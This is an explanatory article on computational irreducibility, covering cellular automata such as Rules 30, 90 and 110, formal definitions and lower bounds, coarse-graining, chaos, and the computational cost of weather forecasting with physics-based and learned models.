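# Computational irreducibility and the limits of explaining complex systems

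## What does it mean to say that a system has no shortcut?

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its later states with substantially less computation than it takes to run the process. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea in the early 1980s while studying very simple computer programs, some of which produced patterns he could find no way to predict. The idea is now part of the study of complex systems, in which many parts interact and the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out from the parts alone.

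Most of the famous successes of theoretical science involve systems that have a shortcut, meaning a method that answers a stated question about a process with substantially less computation than running the process. An astronomer can use a formula to find the position of an idealised planet a thousand years from now without following it through every orbit, and a later date takes hardly any more work. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) gives this as an example of what traditional theory relies on. A process is reducible for a given question if it has a shortcut for that question, so it may be reducible for one question and not for another.

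### Two cellular automata

Cellular automata, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam invented in the 1940s, show the difference most clearly. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a finite number of values, and a rule that sets every cell's next value from the current values of the cells around it. All the cells change at once at each step. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) starts with the simplest kind, a single row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

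Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is only slightly more involved. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black while the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, these are the first rows that grow from one black cell, as MathWorld lists them for Rule 90 and MathWorld's *Rule 30* for the other:

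| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 adds a cell's two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd. Each number in Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two above it, so the Rule 90 pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black and the even numbers white. The numbers in the triangle are the binomial coefficients C(t, k), which count the ways of choosing k things out of t. As Wolfram explains in the notes to his book, the cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is therefore black exactly when t + x is even and C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd.

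A nineteenth-century result of Édouard Lucas shows whether C(t, k) is odd without computing the coefficient, which soon becomes enormous. C(t, k) is odd exactly when k, in binary, has a 1 only in places where t also has a 1. Row 100, for example, is 1100100 in binary. For the cell 28 places left of the centre, k is (100 − 28)/2 = 36, or 0100100. Both of its 1s are in places where the row number also has a 1, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 37, or 0100101. The row number has a 0 in the last place, where k has a 1, so the cell is white. The number of digits to compare is the number of binary digits in t, which grows roughly as log t. A cell in row one million takes twenty comparisons, whereas growing the pattern down to that row takes about a trillion cell updates.

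Nobody knows a comparable method for Rule 30. The pattern widens by two cells at every step, so running t rows takes about t² updates, and finding a cell deep in the middle takes roughly that many with the methods people use. Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), traces the difficulty to a single term. In arithmetic that tracks only whether a number is odd or even, a cell q with left neighbour p and right neighbour r takes the new value p + q + r + qr. Without the product qr this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. When a rule only adds, the effects of separate black cells are independent, so one can compute each alone and then combine them. The product prevents this by making the effect of one cell depend on the colour of the next.

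Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, rewrote Rule 30 in terms of the binomial coefficients that solve Rule 90. This method took no fewer operations than running the rule directly. Nersissian notes that this result gives no lower bound on the work, because another method might need fewer operations. Wolfram offered prizes in 2019 for settling such questions about Rule 30, and no proof has yet ruled out a shortcut.

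Even so, some questions about Rule 30 are easy. The outermost cells of every row are black, because a white cell with exactly one black neighbour always turns black. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves a harder result without running the rule. If a pattern starts with finitely many black cells, no column ever settles permanently on one colour. For example, a column that stayed white forever would require black cells at every second place to its left, without end, which is impossible in a finite pattern.

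### Wolfram's claim

*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) contains the original argument, which starts from the fact that predicting a system also takes computation. A shortcut works when the predictor's computation is more sophisticated than the system's. Some physical systems, however, can act as universal computers, which means that with a suitable starting state they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The predictor's computer is a physical system too, so it is no more powerful than they are. Wolfram concluded that the only way to find out how such a system behaves is to simulate or observe it. Questions about an unlimited future are harder still. Whether a pattern ever dies out may be undecidable, so that no finite procedure gives the right answer for every starting state.

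Wolfram also suggested that irreducibility is common in physics and reducibility perhaps the exception, but he hedged. He described four of the seven cellular automaton patterns he printed as "probably" irreducible, and he closed by allowing that people may still find questions about these systems that are easier to answer. The argument from universality to irreducibility also has a gap, which he acknowledged in 2019. A universal system has some starting state for every computation, but this doesn't establish how much work a particular starting state requires.

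By 2002 Wolfram was making a bolder claim, that there is in effect no way to predict the behaviour of an irreducible system except by going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. He based this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. He thinks they all reach the same highest level, which brains and computers cannot exceed either.

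If the principle is true, scientists have no general advantage over the systems they study, and irreducibility should be found nearly everywhere. But the principle is a hypothesis that Wolfram drew from a large survey of simple programs, and a complicated appearance is weak evidence that a given system is irreducible. Wolfram found a class of systems that look complicated but are reducible, though he suspects that such systems are very rare. People often describe irreducibility as "there is no formula for step n", but Zwirn objects that this means little until someone specifies which operations a formula may use. Measuring the amount of computation avoids that problem, although it leaves open how large a reduction counts as "substantial".

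### Description, running time and the starting state

Irreducibility is about how long a computation takes, not how long a description is. People easily confuse the two because both seem to measure how complicated something is.

The description length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, however long that program runs. An object is incompressible if it has no description much shorter than itself. Consider the center column of cells in Rule 30. Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white cells among the first billion, and his tests have found no significant deviation from randomness. Yet a few lines of code can produce the whole column, so its description length is tiny. Computing the first billion cells still takes around 10¹⁸ cell updates if the program simply applies the rule.

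A record of a billion real coin tosses is the opposite case. It almost certainly has no short description, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n binary digits can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. But finding the millionth toss requires no calculation, because you can look it up in the record.

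Rule 90 and Rule 30 are a simpler example of the same point. "Apply Rule 90 to one black cell a million times" and "apply Rule 30 to one black cell a million times" are equally long descriptions, but only Rule 90 has a known way to find the color of a cell in the last row with twenty comparisons. Logical depth, the running time of an object's shortest or nearly shortest programs, measures some of what description length leaves out.

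Irreducibility is also separate from uncertainty about the starting state. Forecasters never know the present state of the air exactly, and in chaotic systems a small error at the start grows exponentially. But when a cellular automaton starts from one black cell in a white row, its starting state is known exactly. Wolfram used this to distinguish irreducibility from chaos, because a person may have all the information that determines the outcome and still need an irreducible amount of computation to work it out.

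### Predicting, simulating and explaining

Simulating a process means carrying out its steps, or steps very like them, on another machine and reading off the result. Predicting it, in the sense that matters for irreducibility, means reaching the result with substantially less work. In ordinary speech, "predict" covers both. A forecaster who runs a weather model overnight predicts tomorrow's rain by simulating it, and gets the result before the rain arrives because the computer is fast. A fast machine can get ahead of a slow irreducible process in the same way, because irreducibility only limits how much the amount of computation can be reduced.

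Explaining something means giving the reason why it happened, or why it always happens, and a successful simulation may not reveal that reason. Zwirn describes Langton's ant, a cellular automaton with one moving cell. The ant turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, then settles into a repeating pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. Running the simulation shows this happening but doesn't explain why such a simple rule leads to a straight line, or why it takes about 10,000 steps.

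Proof does not guarantee an explanation either. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The reported proof runs to 17 million lines of code in the proof checker Lean, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. By this account, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but have no explanation of why it is true that a person could follow.

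Explanation can also succeed where prediction fails. Nobody can predict the colour of Rule 30's middle cell in a very distant row, but Condrey's proof explains why the column never settles. Once the pattern has been computed, one can also explain any cell by listing the three cells above it, then the cells above those, and so on up to the first row. This explanation is complete, but its length grows with the square of the row number, and it is fair to doubt whether a list of a trillion updates explains anything to anybody.

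### Neural networks

The same doubt now arises about neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Large networks have many billions of weights. A program sets them during training by repeatedly feeding examples to the network, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. In a language model, a forward pass yields a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs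 the next forward pass on the longer text. The final text is called a sampled output, and a second run on the same prompt may give a different one.

A long answer can therefore take thousands of forward passes, each using what the earlier ones produced, much as each row of a cellular automaton is computed from the row before. Anyone with the weights can inspect every pass, record every intermediate number, and repeat a run by fixing the random draws. Neuroscientists and economists have never had anything like this access to what they study.

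Still, the people who build, regulate and use these systems want more than a list of weights. They want to know why a model gave a certain answer and what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. A model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of one hundred tokens, so testing can cover only a vanishingly small fraction of them. To learn about the rest, people need a shortcut, meaning a method that takes far less work than running the model on each prompt.

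## Has any system been proved to have no shortcut?

Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no shortcut, but they constructed those computations for the proof. Nobody has such a proof for Rule 30 or the other usual examples of irreducibility. This is partly because the informal idea of irreducibility must be revised before anyone can prove that a process has it.

### A definition precise enough to prove

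A process is informally called irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to go through all the states before it. No process meets this definition if it is taken literally. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back in the last row. It would produce the correct last row without producing any of the earlier ones, but it would take as long as Rule 30 itself, so it would not be a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, raised this problem and tried to define how far a program may depart from the original sequence of states.

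A method can also skip the earlier states without saving time. Until the 1990s, people assumed that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the digits before it. As Wolfram recounts, Simon Plouffe found a way around this in 1995, but it still takes at least on the order of n steps. A good definition must also concern a single program that works for every n, because for any one n, a fast program can just print the stored answer.

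Zwirn and Delahaye treat a process as a function f, where f(n) is the state after n steps. They model computers as Turing machines, idealised devices that read and write symbols on tapes. The function is irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) must pass through something close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). "Close" means that a fixed second machine can quickly turn the intermediate result into the true state. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the details after Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample. "Quickly" now means within about T(n)/n steps, where T(n) is the time the fastest program for f takes. If that program takes n² steps for a cellular automaton, the second machine may take about n steps, roughly the time needed to write out one row.

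It follows that no program can find f(n) faster, by more than a constant factor, than the best program that lists all the states in order. The proof modifies any program that computes f so that it also lists the states. By definition, such a program passes through intermediate results close to the true states. The modified program pauses at each one, converts it to the true state, writes that down and carries on. About n conversions at T(n)/n steps each add about T(n) steps in total, so the modified program is slower by only a constant factor. Since it lists every state, it can't be faster than the best program that does so. The original program therefore can't be faster than that best program by more than a constant factor.

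The difficulty is in proving the premise, which requires showing that every possible program passes near the earlier states. Zwirn and Delahaye did not show this for any process. They listed candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials and the prime numbers, but some of these were wrong. Zwirn pointed out in 2013 that a program can compute powers or factorials without going through all the earlier ones. In 1985, Lagarias, Miller and Odlyzko had published a method that counts the primes up to x in about x^(2/3) steps, far fewer than it takes to list them.

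The revised definition also applies only to functions that have a fastest program, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program can be replaced by a much faster one. These problems are artificial too, and Zwirn sets them aside. In 2023 he still considered it an open problem whether any function is irreducible in his sense. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, add that the definition involves so many choices of detail that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it.

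### What the neighbouring theorems prove

The time hierarchy theorem proves that shortcuts can reduce the steps needed for some problems only so far. Computers can solve strictly more problems if they have somewhat more time. For example, a machine can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps that no machine can solve in n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

The proof constructs a machine D that reads the description of any machine M, runs M on that description for a limited number of steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a much faster machine always gave the same answers as D. If D received that machine's description, D would have time to run the machine to the end and would then give the opposite answer, so no such machine can exist.

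Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n. Krumm and Müller describe how Seth Lloyd applied the same reasoning to decisions, showing that any general method for predicting a machine's decisions must sometimes take longer than the machine itself. Both results apply to methods that must work for every input, so a shortcut may still exist for a particular input, such as a single black cell.

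In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal. Rule 110 produces small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide, and Cook showed how to arrange them so that the collisions carry out any computation. For any program, there is therefore a starting row that eventually produces a certain pattern if and only if the program halts. Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so no procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether the pattern will ever appear. This limit applies only to predictions about an unlimited future, because the state after any fixed number of steps, such as a million, can always be computed.

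**Rice's theorem.** Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the same kind of undecidability affects almost every question about what programs compute. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property. One such property is giving the output 0 for some input. Jarkko Kari proved a version for the long-run patterns of cellular automata in 1994. But a theorem about all programs doesn't rule out an answer for a particular program, and Condrey's proof about the columns of Rule 30 gives such an answer.

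**P-completeness.** Cook's construction for Rule 110 could be exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one whose running time is only a fixed power of the original machine's, which made the result more relevant to finite times. Combined with the time hierarchy theorem, their work implies that no method can tell, for every starting row, whether a given signal has appeared by row t, in time that grows only as a power of the length of the input and the number of digits in t. Rule 110 therefore has no general shortcut like the digit-by-digit method for Rule 90.

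Neary and Woods also proved that predicting a cell of Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, n. NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors working together can solve much faster, in time polynomial in log n (Aaronson, 2026, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*). A problem in P is P-complete if a simple procedure can translate every problem in P into it. If Rule 110 had a parallel shortcut of this kind, every problem in P would have one, and P would equal NC.

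Most computer scientists think that P and NC differ, but nobody has proved it. Lance Fortnow wrote in late November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that researchers still lack a technique for separating the traditional classes. Researchers also still discover that more problems are in NC. In June 2026 five researchers showed that it contains bipartite matching, the problem of pairing members of two groups who are willing to be paired, which had been an open question since the 1980s.

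Even if P and NC differ, the P-completeness of Rule 110 leaves open whether a single processor could simulate t steps in t^1.5 operations instead of t². A computer with one processor per cell already runs t steps in about t units of time, and P-completeness makes it unlikely that anyone can reduce this to a power of log t.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the middle column of the pattern that Rule 30 produces from one black cell. He asked whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether there is a shortcut for computing the nth cell.

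Erica Jen made some progress on the first question in 1986, when she proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof relies on running Rule 30 sideways. Two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, which helps to determine the next one, and so on. If both columns repeated, everything to their left would repeat as well, which the starting row makes impossible. Nobody has extended the argument to a single column.

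The third question is the closest of the three to irreducibility. Wolfram asks whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. His formal version is slightly stronger, requiring that no program can do it in a constant multiple of n steps. Running the rule takes about n² cell updates, so a proof could win the prize without ruling out a much faster method. A method that took n^1.5 steps would be consistent with a "yes", and for the billionth cell it would take about thirty thousand times less work than running the rule. Wolfram calls the choice of n somewhat arbitrary, and says he knows of no method that takes n^γ steps for any γ below 2.

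A "yes" to the third question would settle the first. If the column eventually repeated, anyone who knew the period could find a distant cell by dividing the row number by the period and looking up the remainder. The reverse doesn't follow, because a sequence can avoid repetition and still have a simple formula. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence never repeats, but its nth term is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise.

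All three questions were open in October 2026, according to the project site *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, which follows work on the first.

### Why lower bounds are hard, and how some fell

To prove that a process has no shortcut, one must prove a lower bound, which is a minimum number of steps that any program needs to do the job. The proof has to cover even programs that nobody has thought of. Wolfram observes that almost all explicit lower bounds are weak, amounting to little more than the time needed to read the input.

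The best-known question of this type is whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers in December not to expect AI to settle it soon. An answer would probably not settle the Rule 30 question, because running Rule 30 for n steps is already quick by the standards of P.

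In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an important algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Each choice of entries with exactly one in every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products, and these signs allow cancellations that make it easy to compute.

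Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, on the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that the permanent has no comparably efficient method that uses only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof gives the stronger bound. For an n-by-n table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a constant. If c is 1, this is about three million for n = 1,000, whereas the best known methods take roughly 2^1000 operations, so the proof doesn't rule out methods far faster than those now known. It also doesn't cover computers that manipulate individual bits, which may be able to use other methods.

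The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about hard problems, has also turned out to be false. It said that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes time exponential in its number of variables. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow judged that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions such as the strong version of this hypothesis soon. Ten years later, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, which also refuted the strong version. As a result, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

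Nobody has found a shortcut to Rule 30's middle column in forty years, but this may be weak evidence that none exists. Many more people had looked for fast ways to solve logical formulas than have looked for this shortcut, and their failure to find one turned out to be poor evidence that there wasn't one.

### Running the same rule faster

Even Rule 30 can be sped up somewhat. One can compute in advance a table that lists, for every possible row of 30 cells, the state of the middle ten cells ten steps later. Each lookup then replaces a hundred cell updates. But the table needs 2^30 entries, about a billion, and a table for blocks twice as wide would need about a billion billion. If the table can grow in proportion to n, the number of operations needed to compute n steps falls from n² to about n²/(log n)². Few people would call this saving substantial when n is large.

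The same idea can be far more powerful in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that John Conway invented in 1970. Each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives if it has two or three. No influence travels faster than one cell per step, so an 8-by-8 square determines its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, stores this result and reuses it wherever and whenever the same 8-by-8 square appears. It then combines stored results to find the centre of a 16-by-16 square after four steps, a 32-by-32 square after eight, and so on.

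In a highly repetitive pattern, most squares have appeared before, and each doubling of a square's size also doubles the number of steps Hashlife can jump. It can follow such patterns for trillions of steps with modest computation. In a disordered pattern, nearly every square is new, and Hashlife may be slower than simply running the rule.

The Game of Life is universal, and Zwirn notes that no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. So a universal system can have enormous shortcuts from some starting states and perhaps none from others. Wolfram doubts that storing and reusing earlier results would speed up Rule 30 much because, he points out, all blocks of cells appear about equally often in its rows.

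### Simple laws at a larger scale

People often need less than the exact state of a system. In an example from Krumm and Müller, an astronomer can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. In papers from 2004 and 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata allow something similar. They used coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed state with a summary and checking whether the summary follows a law of its own.

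They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a colour for each possible block, which gives a shorter, coarser row. They then look for a rule that updates the coarse row correctly. A coarse rule is valid if, for every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for one step. Checking every combination of three neighbouring blocks is enough to establish this.

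Rule 146 is simple enough to check by hand. It produces disordered-looking patterns from a random row, and its table is:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| New middle cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can group the cells into blocks of three and colour a block black if it is 111 and white otherwise. Three neighbouring cells can all be black in the next row only if the five cells above them are all black. This is because a cell is black only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. If the three above the first cell are 001, the three above the second begin with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 gives black. If they are 100, the three above the second must be 001, so the third cell can't be black for the same reason. The three above the first cell must therefore be 111, and so must the three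 above the second and third, since 110 doesn't give black. By the same argument, the five black cells can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine.

A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black at the start. This is Rule 128, under which solid black regions shrink steadily from both ends. It gives a shortcut for predicting whether a block in Rule 146 will be solid black after t steps, where t is a multiple of three. The prediction only requires checking whether 2t + 3 cells in the starting row are all black, whereas running the rule would take about t² updates. But the summary treats the other seven kinds of block as the same, so it leaves out the disorder that makes Rule 146 look complicated.

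Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid coarse-grained rules for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata, including Rule 110, which is universal. So a process can follow a simple law at a larger scale even when some questions about its details are undecidable.

How useful such a law is depends on the summary. Under Rule 110, for instance, the pattern 01010 can occur only in the starting row, because no row produces it. If one colours that block black and the other 31 five-cell blocks white, the coarse row is all white from the first step onward, whatever the starting row, so the coarse law is perfectly accurate but almost useless.

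Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse rule for 16 automata, including Rule 30. Zwirn takes this as a sign that some automata may be impossible to coarse-grain, but it could also reflect the limits of the search. There are 256 ways to colour the eight possible blocks of three cells black or white, 65,536 ways for blocks of four, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in 2006 that the chance of finding a valid coarse rule approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. But larger blocks can also discard more detail, so a rule found this way may not answer the original question.

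### A matter of degree

A more general objection to the concept is that it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Some systems are easier to predict than others, and calling a system irreducible doesn't show how hard it is to predict or which parts of its behaviour are hard. Chemists and ecologists both use coarse-grained models, but chemical models often remain accurate under new conditions, while ecological models often fail. This difference matters to anyone who relies on a prediction, and calling both systems irreducible because nobody can work out the motion of every atom would hide it.

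The objection is strongest against the informal use of the word. Complexity theory already treats difficulty as a matter of degree, measured by how the work grows with the number of steps. Finding a cell's value after t steps takes about log t comparisons for Rule 90 and, with lookup tables, about t²/(log t)² operations for Rule 30. The third prize question is only whether a multiple of t operations would be enough. A claim that a system has no shortcut is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the question, the starting states and the size of the saving it rules out.

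## Is chaos the same limit?

Chaos and irreducibility are different limits on prediction, and a system can have either one without the other. Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be predicted from imperfect knowledge of its starting state, while irreducibility limits how much the computation can be shortened.

### A chaotic system with a formula

The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small differences grow. Suppose two copies of a system start a tiny distance d apart. As long as the distance between them stays small, it is about d × e^(λn) after n steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos.

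A standard example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022, with no obvious pattern. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, which means that errors double at each step on average. In fifty steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and becomes as large as the whole range of possible values. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would add only ten steps to the prediction.

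Yet the map has a closed-form solution. Any x between 0 and 1 is the squared sine of some angle θ, and the map takes it to 4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

This formula is a shortcut. If the starting angle is an exact fraction of a half-turn, such as 1/1,000,003, one can ignore whole half-turns and find the angle after a trillion steps with about forty squarings. Most starting values need more work, because the formula uses roughly one binary digit of the starting angle for every step. Even then, leaving aside logarithmic factors, the work for n steps grows in proportion to n, whereas applying the rule n times with enough digits takes about n² operations. But the formula does not help someone who knows the starting value to only fifteen decimal places and wants the value at the hundredth step.

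Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, describes a family of chaotic systems that behave like this and calls them "chaotic, but not complex". Predicting one of them t steps ahead requires knowing about t digits of its starting state, but then one only has to look up the right digit.

Rule 30 is the opposite case. When it starts from one black cell, there is no error to grow, yet nobody has a formula for the middle column. *Origins of Randomness in Physical Systems* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that turbulence in fluids may likewise look random because of the system's own computation rather than outside noise.

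The two difficulties can also add up. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) discusses an argument by Landgrebe and Smith that relies on both. When equations have no exact solution, a computer has to approximate, and in a chaotic system the approximation errors grow. For the logistic map, at least, simulation is still possible but takes more computation, since carrying one extra binary digit per step keeps the errors small.

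### Unpredictable from an exact start

Moore's main result concerns systems that are unpredictable in a stronger sense. In his ordinary chaotic systems, the state is an endless row of digits, and each step shifts the row by one place. His new systems rewrite a few digits near the centre, then shift the row left or right depending on what those digits were. A Turing machine does essentially the same thing to its tape, so these systems can carry out any computation. Moore showed that a single particle bouncing among a finite number of mirrors could follow such a rule, with the digits of its position acting as the tape.

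Asking whether the particle will ever enter a certain region is then the same as asking whether a program will halt. No procedure can answer this for every starting position, even when the position is known exactly. Many long-run averages, including the Lyapunov exponent, are undecidable in the same way, so there is no general way to tell whether such a system is chaotic. In the example Moore simulated, nearby states moved apart more slowly than exponentially, so the system was less sensitive to its starting state than the logistic map, but it was much harder to predict. He identified this difficulty with Wolfram's irreducibility, because the best one can do is run the system and see what happens.

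As with Rule 110, the undecidability concerns an unlimited future. The construction also requires the particle's position to hold an unlimited number of digits. In a real box of mirrors, even a slight vibration would scramble all but the first few digits, so uncertainty about the state would ruin a prediction long before undecidability became relevant.

### Why weather forecasts run out

Weather forecasters face both limits, since they measure the atmosphere imperfectly and then have to compute what it will do. A physics-based forecasting model divides the air into boxes and uses the equations of fluid motion to step forward from the best estimate of its present state. With errors as large as today's, the difference between two forecasts doubles about once a day, according to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

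If errors of every size grew at that rate, halving the error in the starting state would always add another day to the forecast, so forecasts could be extended without limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there is a limit, because smaller errors grow faster. An error in a small eddy soon spoils the forecast of the whole eddy, then spreads to larger eddies and eventually to storms and planetary waves.

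In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another turns over in about 63% of the time. If an error takes a time T to spoil the forecast of the largest eddies, an error that starts in ever smaller ones takes T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …), which never exceeds about 2.7T. Better measurements can extend the forecast towards that limit but not past it. The sum is only an illustration, because the atmosphere follows this pattern only at scales below about 400 kilometres.

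The usual figure for the horizon for weather prediction is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own model left out some important processes. More realistic simulations have given horizons of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

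Selz and Craig tested the idea with ICON, a physics-based model developed in Germany. They ran it from slightly different starting states, with differences ranging from the size of today's errors down to a thousandth of that. Reducing the errors to about a tenth of today's size steadily lengthened the forecast. Further reductions helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error a user will accept, but the levelling off is what Lorenz predicted. Forecasters haven't reached this limit yet because, as Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* explains, measurement errors are still large enough to matter more than the butterfly effect, the rapid spread of tiny errors.

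### Much cheaper forecasts

Learned weather models have greatly reduced the computation needed for a forecast. Such a model is a neural network trained on about forty years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast made the approach famous in 2023. It beat the best operational system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026).

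Weather services now run learned models every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly varied forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables out to 15 days. For rain, the improvement gives up to one extra day of warning. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, though it tends to underestimate their strength. ECMWF (2026) describes a second version, launched in May 2026, that also forecasts waves and snow cover.

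The US weather agency, NOAA, has its own system based on GraphCast. A 16-day forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources that the agency's physics-based model needs (NOAA, 2025). The agency's learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by about a day, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that combining it with the physics-based ensemble gives even better results.

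These comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of the learned models. AIFS works on a 31-kilometre grid and the physics-based system on a 9-kilometre one, so AIFS handles only about a twelfth as many columns of air. The energy figures also leave out training, as TechSpot's *NOAA rolls out AI weather models* points out for NOAA's system. Learned models still depend on physics-based ones, which supply their starting states and helped produce the weather records used to train them.

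Even so, forecasting large-scale weather turned out to take far less computation than solving the equations of motion in small steps. Few people expected this. Lorenz, among others, doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and by one estimate, doing so would take 10³⁰ years of records. This is another case in which not knowing of a shortcut was poor evidence that none existed.

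A learned model with six-hour steps takes 60 steps to forecast 15 days, while ICON takes between 9,000 and 288,000, depending on its grid. The saving is a large constant factor, since a forecast twice as long still takes twice as many steps in both. The shortcut for Rule 90 jumps straight to a later step with work that hardly grows with the number of steps skipped, and nobody has found a similar one for the weather.

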